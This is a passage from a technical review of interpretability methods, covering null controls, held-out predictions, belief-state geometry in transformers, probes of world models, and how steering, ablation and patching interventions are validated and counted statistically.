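Patil and colleagues instead used five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations for comparison, and required the network being tested to beat the 95th percentile of their scores. Linear probes passed for 16 of 25 fields, and the best sparse autoencoder features passed for 13. On the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth bump that spreads out, probes reached an R² of nearly 1 in every network, trained or not. The target was so easy that even the network trained on this equation, which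 had solved it with an error of 0.1%, could hardly score higher than the others. The Burgers equation, whose solution develops a sharp shock, was more informative. A probe recovered its diffusion term, one of the quantities that must balance for the equation to hold, with an R² of 0.66, while the 95th percentile for the comparison networks was 0.07.

These null networks don't rule out another explanation, which is that the trained network represents its own output and some terms of the equation are easy to calculate from that. To check this, the researchers used a cubic polynomial to predict each term from position, time and output. In one version of the Burgers equation, the polynomial reached 0.84 for the term that describes how the wave carries itself along, but only 0.36 for the diffusion term. The probe reached 0.99 for both, so the diffusion term is better evidence that the hidden layer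 holds more than position, time and output.

A null can also remove too little. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists randomly rotating the activations as one option, which is reasonable for testing a claim about individual neurons, but it is useless for a ridge probe. Ridge regression penalizes only the length of the weights, which rotation preserves, so every rotated copy gets exactly the same score as the original, and the p-value is 1 no matter what the network contains.

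The choice of control matters for interventions too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared a fitted direction's effect on a model with the effects of two kinds of control. Random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations test whether any typical direction would have an effect. Directions fitted to shuffled labels test whether the fitting procedure can produce the effect without the right labels. The shuffled-label comparison was stricter, and only that comparison discriminated.

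### How often a criterion accepts a wrong map

We can use the same idea to test a criterion instead of a finding. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) defines the null acceptance rate as the share of deliberately empty or wrong candidates that a criterion accepts. How often it accepts genuine candidates also matters, because a criterion that rejects everything has a null acceptance rate of zero.

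A sensible criterion can accept a description that carries no information, as an example from physics shows. Physicists often want a simplified description of a system in which the current values predict the future ones. A description that assigns zero to every state meets this criterion perfectly, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Requiring the description to preserve quantities chosen beforehand ruled it out on all 129.

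The paper then fitted linear maps between Pythia models of different sizes. It accepted a map if either its R² on held-out text or the CKA between the two sets of activations was above 0.5. For each of four pairs of layers, it tested five nulls, including a map fitted to mismatched pairs and the real map followed by a random rotation. Of the 20 nulls, 12 met the criterion. The rotation lowered the median R² from 0.82 to −0.96 but left CKA at 0.61, because CKA doesn't depend on the map.

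CKA alone accepted all 12, and R² alone would have accepted two, so the high rate is little evidence against R² on held-out data. R² does need held-out data, because when the researchers scored maps on the inputs used to fit them, it accepted 80% of the nulls with eight inputs and 20% with 8,192. They also changed one model's activations, used the map to carry the change over to the other model, and tested whether the effects on the two models' outputs matched. That test rejected all 20 nulls and accepted the real map for all four pairs.

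A null acceptance rate of zero isn't enough either. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and labeled each feature with the next token whose frequency rose by the largest factor when the feature was active. They accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. This criterion rejected all 16 nulls, but they were easy to reject. The closest imitation, a real feature's direction with noise added, scored at most 1.2, while the features it imitated scored at least 137.

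To test the accepted labels, the researchers ablated each feature and checked whether predictions of its token got worse by more than other predictions did. As controls, they used features that were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Of the 405 features they could test, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the matched controls. The labels clearly carry information about what the features do, but more than half failed the test.

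Some of those failures may be due to flaws in the test. To check, the researchers also ablated directions computed to affect a given token, which the test should detect. It often missed them in the two larger-model cases, so a failure there is little evidence against a label. In the two smaller-model cases, it detected 90% of these directions and supported 40% of the labeled features. Adding a feature where it was normally inactive supported some labels that ablation had not, which left 30% with no support from either intervention.

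## Testing predictions that the map was not fitted to

If a map beats its null models, chance and the fitting procedure can't explain its score, but the map may still hold only for the data used to fit it. Researchers test this by using the map to predict results it was not fitted to. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the map the less likely a wrong map was to make it.

### From new examples to new tasks

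These checks run roughly from the easiest to pass to the hardest:

| What is new in the test | Example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | New prompts about the same seven weekdays | The fit picked up noise in its training data |
| Concepts | A weekday, a word or a branch of the tree of life left out of the fit | The map places each item separately and misses what connects them |
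| Kind of input | Negated statements, for a truth probe fitted to plain ones | The map follows something that accompanied the concept only in the original data |
| Task | A network trained to predict moves learns to answer another question about the board | The network doesn't generalize from the structure, even if a probe can find it |
| The structure itself | A shape calculated from theory before anyone looks inside the network | The theory is wrong, the network predicts poorly, or it holds the information in another form |

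The maps in earlier sections had mixed results on these checks. For example, rotations between language models worked for held-out words, but a truth probe fitted to plain statements failed on negated ones.

A failure counts against a map only if the network handles the new inputs correctly. If a language model can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones, we shouldn't expect a probe on its activations to do so. The order of the tests is also only rough, because predicting a shape in advance is a weak test if the network's output already determines that shape.

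### A shape calculated in advance

A hidden Markov process moves between states that an observer can't see and prints a symbol at each step. One such process, called Mess3, has three states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then prints the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

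An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can keep a belief, which is a probability for each state. The belief starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and after the letter A it is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for movement, so the probability of the first state becomes

0.85 × 0.9 + 0.075 × 0.05 + 0.075 × 0.05 = 0.7725,

and the other two states get 0.11375 each. The observer then multiplies each number by the probability that the state prints B, which gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing by their sum gives the new belief, (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the letters had come in the order B, A, the belief would be (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the order matters.

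In general, if η is the belief written as a row and x is the new symbol, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and printing x.

The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter shrinks and distorts the set of possible beliefs and pulls it toward one corner. The set therefore consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each made of three still smaller copies, and so on. This fractal depends only on the rules of the process, so researchers can draw it before training a network.

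In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3. They used linear regression to predict the belief for each input from the final activation, a list of 64 numbers. When they plotted the predicted beliefs, the fractal appeared in fine detail.

They ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Fitting the regression on 20% of the inputs and testing it on the other 80% gave a similar error. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near the center of the triangle, so it can't produce a fractal from arbitrary activations.

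Mess3 is still an easy case. If b is the belief in the first state, the probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 + 0.659b, and the same formula holds for the other letters and their states. A correct prediction of the next letter therefore determines the belief. A network that predicts well will have something close to this shape near its output, whether or not it tracks hidden states. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, this world model would not count as emergent.

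Shai and colleagues also studied a process without this shortcut. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs the researchers read from the network matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore keeps information that is useful only for later predictions.

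The regression found these beliefs only when it used the activations from all the layers together. The theory allows for this, since a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next bit before the output layer. But the theory didn't predict which layers would hold the shape. It also doesn't require the beliefs to be linear, and someone has built a transformer by hand that solves this task without representing them linearly.

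### A sharp picture from an unused direction

The 2024 study didn't test whether the network uses these beliefs to make predictions. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network. They fitted one linear probe without a penalty on large weights, as in the original study, and others with a ridge penalty.

To see why the penalty matters, consider the directions that PCA finds in the activations. Let c be the covariance between the target and the activations along one direction, v the variance along that direction, n the number of examples and λ the strength of the penalty. The probe's weight on the direction is

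c ÷ (v + λ/n).

Suppose one direction has c = 0.1 and v = 1, and another has c = 0.0001 and v = 0.0001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 1, so the probe gives the larger weight to the direction that barely varies. With a penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.099 and 0.0099. In the Mess3 network, the unpenalized probe put 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with almost no variance.

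This probe produced the sharpest picture of the fractal, while the ridge probe's was visibly distorted. Even on held-out sequences, its error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's. But changing the activations along its directions hardly affected the network's predictions, whereas changing them along the ridge probe's directions mostly shifted the predictions as the theory implies. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its performance on this intervention, which gave the ridge probe some advantage.

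New examples therefore didn't expose the problem in Mess3, but they did in Llama 2, where the researchers fitted probes to predict people's birth years. They measured error on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. The unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new people, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28.

### Predictions with less room for fitting

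Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, repeated the Mess3 experiment on 16 new networks, training them ten times as long as the original. The error of the linear readout fell steadily as the networks' predictions improved. In one network trained a hundred times as long as the original, the error eventually rose a little and began to level off. A transformer of limited size can't compute the exact beliefs, so it may settle on a nearby shape. Farrugia-Roberts came up with this explanation after seeing the rise, then used it to predict the leveling off before it happened, though the simplest version of the explanation didn't match the size of the changes.

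Theory can also predict how a network computes the beliefs. Exact updating takes the letters one after another, but attention reads all the earlier letters at once and adds up their contributions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, calculated the result if attention simply adds a separate correction for each letter. The weight on a letter n steps back should then be proportional to

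(1 − 3x)ⁿ,

where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.15, the weight shrinks to 55% of its previous value at each step, and attention in a trained one-layer transformer closely followed this pattern. The added corrections also form a different fractal from the true beliefs. It matched the activations after attention for a middle range of Mess3 settings, and the MLP then reshaped it into the belief fractal.

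These matches were partly after the fact, since the researchers had already seen the unexpected fractal and the decay in attention when they developed the theory. Another consequence of the theory provides stronger evidence. If x is above 1/3, then 1 − 3x is negative, and the weights should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, so one attention head shouldn't be enough. One-head networks did represent the beliefs incompletely and predict less well, and adding a second head fixed this.

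Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, calculated two possible structures and checked which one the activations matched. They combined five independent hidden processes so that the network received a single token at each step. In the first structure, the network tracks beliefs about all 3⁵ = 243 combinations of hidden states, which takes 242 dimensions. In the second, it tracks each process separately, which takes two dimensions per process, or ten in all.

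The prediction was that 95% of the variance in the activations would occupy 135 dimensions in the first case and 10 in the second. In the trained network it occupied 11. This network's activations had only 120 numbers, too few for 135 dimensions, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Counting dimensions doesn't require fitting the activations to the beliefs, so the result avoids the problem with unpenalized probes. The remaining 5% of the variance could still hold information about combinations.

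Nobody knows what hidden process would describe ordinary text, so this test can't be run on large language models. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) instead searches Gemma 2 9B for groups of autoencoder features whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Such a shape may represent a belief, or it may arise because each feature covers a different kind of context. If it represents a belief, a point's position in it should predict the next token better than any single feature can.

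Five of 13 groups passed this test on points near the corners, points in the interior, or both. None of the three groups of randomly chosen features passed. But the test compares three or four coordinates with one feature, and combining several features might improve predictions even if the features don't represent a belief. Steering scores for the random groups also overlapped with those for most of the real groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

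### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. The simulator followed Newton's laws, but the network saw only the positions of the planets and the star at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next positions had an R² above 0.9999. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine motion in Newton's theory.

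A probe can't settle this, because activations may contain several structures and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses when it learns something new. The researchers therefore developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalizes from a few examples. For example, they trained a simpler network in the same study on the moves of a walker on a line of five positions. Starting at position 1, the moves "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2.

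1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to track, here the walker's position.
2. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences of moves accordingly.
3. Train a copy of the network on these examples and record its predictions for new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different labelings, starting from the original network each time.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences. Two that end at the same position should get the same prediction, and two that end at different positions should often get different ones.

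Researchers don't need to decide which generalization from the examples is correct, and the result doesn't depend on how they encode the state. The choice of encoding had led to misleading results in the early probes of Othello-GPT. For planets, whose states vary continuously, the researchers compared the network with a simple model that was given the true state. If the simple model gives similar predictions for two inputs, the network should too.

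They often didn't. The orbit network gave similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in similar ones.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A simple model that was given the true state led to Newton's formula every time. A search like this always returns some formula, so the results don't mean that the network contains five laws of gravity, only that its predictions don't follow Newton's.

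An obvious objection is that a planet's mass hardly affects its path around a star, so positions alone can't reveal the size of the force. Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct force values from each test orbit, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of more similar mass, and the network failed again.

The results for Othello are harder to interpret. The transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. The same architecture started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning the game didn't help. The trained network was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves.

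But learning the game helped with some new tasks. When the researchers trained both networks to identify which color had more discs, the one that had learned Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. The test of different boards also used only reorderings of moves from short openings. The result is evidence that the network doesn't generalize from the full board after a few examples, which is compatible with earlier findings that a linear probe can read the board.

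### Kepler or Newton

A failed prediction may also reflect how the researchers trained the network. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that a linear readout of the released network's token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately if it represents positions poorly.

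They changed three things in their own, simpler simulations of one planet around a fixed sun. They gave the network coordinates as continuous numbers. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, because small errors otherwise grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could see.

| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
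|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Given a long history of positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue it, which is closer to Kepler's description of planetary motion than to Newton's. Given only two positions, it represents the force much more precisely. The network predicted more accurately with the long history, even though it was less Newtonian.

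This result doesn't reverse the earlier one, because a probe reading the force is a weaker check than using it in a new task. Over a short time step, the force is also roughly proportional to

next position − 2 × current position + previous position.

A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two therefore has nearly all the information a linear probe needs to calculate the force. Liu and colleagues used linear probes and a single time step, whereas the earlier study used two time steps. Running the inductive bias probe on the two-position network would show whether that network also generalizes as Newton's theory would.

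### Writing the prediction down first

Researchers who see the results before choosing a prediction can nearly always find one that succeeds. Preregistration prevents this by setting the prediction, the measurement and the passing score in advance. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) traces the practice from clinical trials and psychology to a 2020 machine learning workshop, where reviewers judged experimental plans before any results existed.

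Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* builds preregistration into a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers first derive a prediction from the proposed mechanism, register it before generating the test data, and test it on networks they did not use to form the hypothesis. Next, they intervene on the mechanism, using controls and changes of different sizes. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in a new setting without readjusting the method's parameters.

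Bugaud applied this to a mechanism in small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. On 300 newly trained networks, the registered prediction ranked a positive case above a negative one 97% of the time. The preregistered thresholds ruled out 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. The claim also held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) set six predictions and a passing score for each before computing any held-out result for a model, and reported both the misses and the successes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) adds a category for predictions it could not score because the measuring method had failed its own check. Without that category, researchers might count a broken test as evidence against a hypothesis, or drop the test without reporting it. The study also listed in advance results that would count against its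 claims. Seven of these applied, and two occurred. Lin and Liu recommend a similar statement for the assumptions behind causal claims when researchers can't test those assumptions directly.

Outsiders can't always check when a "preregistered" prediction was written. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), the term means that a prediction was saved in a file with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint in the project's own records. A public registry is stronger evidence, because a researcher could write several private predictions and show only the one that succeeded.

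Testing on new networks takes little compute when the networks are small. Training 300 copies of a large language model is impractical, so researchers can instead form the hypothesis on one family of models, fix the layer and the passing score, and test it on families from other developers.

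## Changing the activations to see whether the model uses them as mapped

A map can predict new results correctly and still describe information that the network doesn't use, because information affects later layers only if their weights respond to it. As Joshi and colleagues point out, many probes using different directions can also reach the same accuracy, so accuracy can't show which of those directions the network uses, if any.

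Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that relying on probes alone can misidentify the layers in which a model uses an activation. They studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counted shapes in an image without error. The transformer keeps an activation for each patch of the image and gathers its answer in an extra token called CLS. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from a single object's activation with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that activation no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the objects were much less accurate, yet replacing an object's activation could change the answer.

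### Ablation, steering and patching

Researchers choose an intervention according to what they want to claim:

| Intervention | New activation | What it tests | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (vᵀh)v | Whether the network needs the direction | Remove as many random directions |
| Steering | h + αv | Whether adding the direction is enough to change the output | Add a random direction and an unrelated concept's direction at matched strength |
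| Patching | h + RRᵀ(hₛ − h) | Whether the value stored there has the claimed content | Copy from an input with the same value, and copy an unrelated variable |

Here h is the original activation, v is a direction of length one, α is the strength, and hₛ is the activation from a second input. The columns of R are the perpendicular directions that the researcher copies. Patching is another name for an interchange intervention.

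If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), ablation gives (0, 4). Zero may be an unusual value for the first coordinate, so researchers often set that coordinate to its average instead.

A single direction rarely holds everything a probe could use. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes a probe's direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats until no linear probe works. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes their control, which removed the same number of random directions. Elazar's team found that how well a probe reads a property need not match how much the network's performance depends on it. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), later work added that the removal must be complete, leaving no trace of the property, and selective, leaving unrelated information intact.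 If performance falls further than with random directions, it depends on something in the removed subspace, and the selectivity check helps show whether that is the named property.

If performance doesn't fall, the network may not use the property, the removal may have missed a nonlinear copy, or another part of the network may have compensated. Circuits can be redundant, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose one component normally supplies the answer and a backup takes over only when the first is inactive. The answer then survives ablating the first component alone, but not ablating both. Patching the first component with a value from another input can reveal its role, because the component remains active, so the backup stays off and the output follows the new value. If both components always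 contribute, patching one moves the output only partway toward the other input's answer. Researchers should therefore try patching, and ablate several layers together, before concluding that the network doesn't use a property.

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the network normally relies on that direction. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets three requirements. For example, adding the "Paris" direction must make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, adding the "Tokyo" direction must have the opposite effect, and adding random directions must have neither effect.

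Beating a random direction isn't enough to show that a steering vector's effect is specific to its task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with function vectors, which are directions meant to represent a task. In Llama, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and four comparison directions of equal length had at most 0.09. In Qwen, the right vector scored 0.54, which was higher than a random direction (0.18) but lower than three non-random comparison directions (0.61 to 0.67), so the effect wasn't specific to the task.

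The same study kept the task fixed but changed which label stood for which answer. The unedited models switched to the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't switch with them. The steering vector was partly pushing the models toward a particular label rather than toward the idea of a correct answer.

Patching can show that a map is only roughly right. Huang and Chang used an image of two objects and another of only the first object. When they copied the first object's middle-layer activation from the two-object image into the other, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The object was identical in both images, so its activation must have carried information about the rest of the scene. If that information were the total count, copying from an image of three objects should change the answer to 3. But when they copied a rectangle's activation from an image of a rectangle and two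 squares into an image of the rectangle alone, the answer rose only to 2, so the activation affects the count but doesn't hold the total.

### Dose and side effects

A good map predicts how far the output should move, and which other outputs should move with it. To test this, researchers need a measure of strength that works across layers and models, because adding a vector of length 4 matters much more to an activation of length 10 than to one of length 100. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses

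η = ‖αv‖ ÷ (average length of the layer's activations),

which is 0.4 in one case and 0.04 in the other. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had earlier used a similar ratio to compare probes, lenses and sparse autoencoders. They found that interventions often made the text less coherent and that simply prompting the model worked better.

Raj studied seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four chat models. For each behavior, he chose a layer and then how strongly to change its activations, picking the strength that had the largest effect on the behavior while keeping losses on three general benchmarks within a limit. He then tested the same settings on new data. The behavioral effects carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But with a limit of one percentage point, only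 37.5% of the settings passed both the behavioral and the benchmark tests, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five.

The low figure at the one-point limit may partly reflect the size of the benchmarks, because a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit. If steering changed 4% of the answers on 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the average loss would be zero, but the interval would still reach down to about −1 point. However, some settings passed even though they damaged abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

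Two directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. An alternative is to match their effect on the output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) ÷ p′(w)),

where p(w) and p′(w) are the probabilities of token w before and after the intervention. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) recommends matching directions by their KL on text unrelated to the target behavior.

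It also identifies a problem with a common control, in which researchers randomly swap the positive and negative labels within pairs and then recompute the direction. The swaps cancel much of what the pairs have in common, but rescaling the result to full strength magnifies whatever is left. If every pair has the same difference, the rescaled control is either the real direction or its exact opposite, unless the swaps cancel completely. Such a control can have a large effect because it still contains the concept, so researchers should report how closely it aligns with the real direction.

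The choice of matching can determine which method does better in a comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, used a fixed set of autoencoder features related to grammar. They calculated the strength of each feature in two ways, with the autoencoder's encoder and with a least-squares fit. Using each set of strengths, they copied the features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to see whether Llama 3.1 8B would switch between "is" and "are".

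On 304 new inputs, the encoder's version produced 175 switches. When the researchers gave the least-squares version the same total length, it missed 11 of those switches and produced one on another input. When they matched KL instead, the two versions produced the same switches. The average difference between their effects was 0.181 logits (the units of a token's score before softmax) with equal length and 0.021 with equal KL. A researcher who matched only length could have concluded that the two versions identify somewhat different mechanisms.

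KL matching has an advantage because it uses the model's output on the input being tested, including the probabilities of "is" and "are". Leaving those two words out of the calculation raised the difference to 0.029 and lost two switches. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", equalizing length separately at each token gave the closest match. No single rule is best, so a comparison should report results under more than one. Agreement between the two versions doesn't show that either describes the model correctly.

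### Activations the network never produces

An intervention can create an activation unlike any that the network produces on its own. Suppose the natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that activations diverged from natural ones in practice when they added differences between average activations, used autoencoder reconstructions, and swapped subspaces found with distributed alignment search (DAS).

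Divergence is harmless to a claim about the output if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. For a layer with weights W, any change δ with Wδ = 0 is harmless, because W(h + δ) = Wh. Researchers sometimes want such a change, for example to confirm that a direction has no effect on the output.

Divergence is harmful when it activates a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues constructed a small example with three hidden units, where a total above zero means category A:

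| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second case: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

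The steering vector is the average of A minus the average of B, or (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). It turns both B cases into A, but in the first case it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation uses. A researcher who looked only at the output might think they had found how the network recognizes A.

Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the steered activation still gives A in most contexts, but a moderate signal from elsewhere in the network moves it into a third category. Without the intervention, the same signal would not produce that category.

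Grant and colleagues detect divergence by comparing natural and altered activations using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points must move to become the other. They use the distance between two natural samples as a baseline. They also suggest checking for units that become active only after the intervention, repeating the intervention in varied contexts, and moving the altered activation back to the nearest natural region to see whether the effect remains.

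In the example, the nearest point between the two A cases is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and its total is 0. The effect disappears, which shows the role of unit 3. But this point is also the average of the two A cases, and the network doesn't classify it as A, so averages of natural activations can be unnatural too.

Their proposed remedy changes how DAS learns its directions. In the network that adds three numbers, putting a partial sum of 9 into an input with z = 5 should produce an activation like those of other inputs with a partial sum of 9 and z = 5. Let ĥ be the altered activation and h* the average of those natural ones. Training adds a penalty,

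ε(½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)),

where ε sets its weight. In the price-checking task that Wu and colleagues had studied in Alpaca, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a simulated task, training on a version of the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% both ways. The resulting directions also worked better on categories left out of training. The penalty only makes hidden pathways less likely, and its target is an average, which may itself be unnatural.

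### Steering along a curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, a straight line between two of them passes through territory the network never visits. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes from activation h₀ to h₁:

straight(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

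where t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are positions along the curve, and s turns a position into an activation.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, they averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities, then measured how far the outputs were from this second curve during steering.

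They also ran the test in reverse. They took a route along the output curve, searched for activations that would produce those outputs, and checked whether those activations followed the activation curve. The R² values below measure how closely the activations followed it, with a straight line for comparison.

| Task | Straying from natural outputs: straight | Straying: curved | R² with the activation curve: straight line | R²: path found from outputs |
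|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any day.

Part of this result follows from the method. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model is bound to name those days along the way. Straight segments joining the same averages would be a stricter comparison, because they would separate the benefit of the curve's shape from the benefit of passing through those averages. The reverse test avoids this problem, since nothing forces its search through the averages, but the search was limited to 32 dimensions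 in which the natural activations vary most.

The layer also matters, because Feucht and colleagues traced the model's calendar arithmetic to layer 18, so steering at layer 28 changes an answer that the model has largely worked out. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they manipulated outputs directly and not intermediate steps. Gupta and colleagues found that the gaps between weekdays don't represent times of day. The steering result doesn't conflict with this, because an activation halfway between two days only has to divide probability between them.

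The method also worked on surfaces. After a model read random walks on a 5×5 grid of arbitrary words, steering could move its position on the grid horizontally with almost no vertical change. In a network that predicts video of a car on a hill, curved steering moved the car smoothly, while straight steering blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of side effects. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's probabilities for the next number came to match that bell curve, so the researchers could calculate an average and a spread from them. With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for averages from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

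The researchers then tried to move the expected average from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding part of the difference between the activations for 700 and 300 raised the average but made the spread much larger. Steering along the curve kept the spread close to 100. Both interventions would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the average.

Probes identified the average with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but steering along a probe's direction also disturbed the spread. A probe trained to separate two neighboring averages worked poorly on distant ones, so no single direction represents the average over the whole range. A method that adjusted the probe's direction during steering held the spread steady only between about 300 and 500. Both studies used quantities with a known order, and nobody has yet shown that refusal or sycophancy has a comparable curve.

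### How many interventions are enough?

An accuracy of 92% might come from 50 interventions or 5,000. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an estimate of what an unlimited number of tests would give. The researcher first states how they will choose inputs and interventions, and uses a score between 0 and 1 for each test. If they fix the number of tests n in advance and draw them independently, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

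√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

of the true one. This is Hoeffding's inequality.

For 1,000 swaps and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(3.69 ÷ 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 92% therefore puts the true accuracy between 87.7% and 96.3%, which isn't enough to claim at least 90%. Reducing the margin to two points takes 4,612 swaps. A Bonferroni correction for testing 20 layers raises the number of swaps needed for a five-point margin from 738 to 1,337 per layer. A thousand swaps built from the same 50 sentences shouldn't be counted as independent tests.

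This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. To allow for that, Asiaee divides the permitted error over all possible stopping points, giving the nth one

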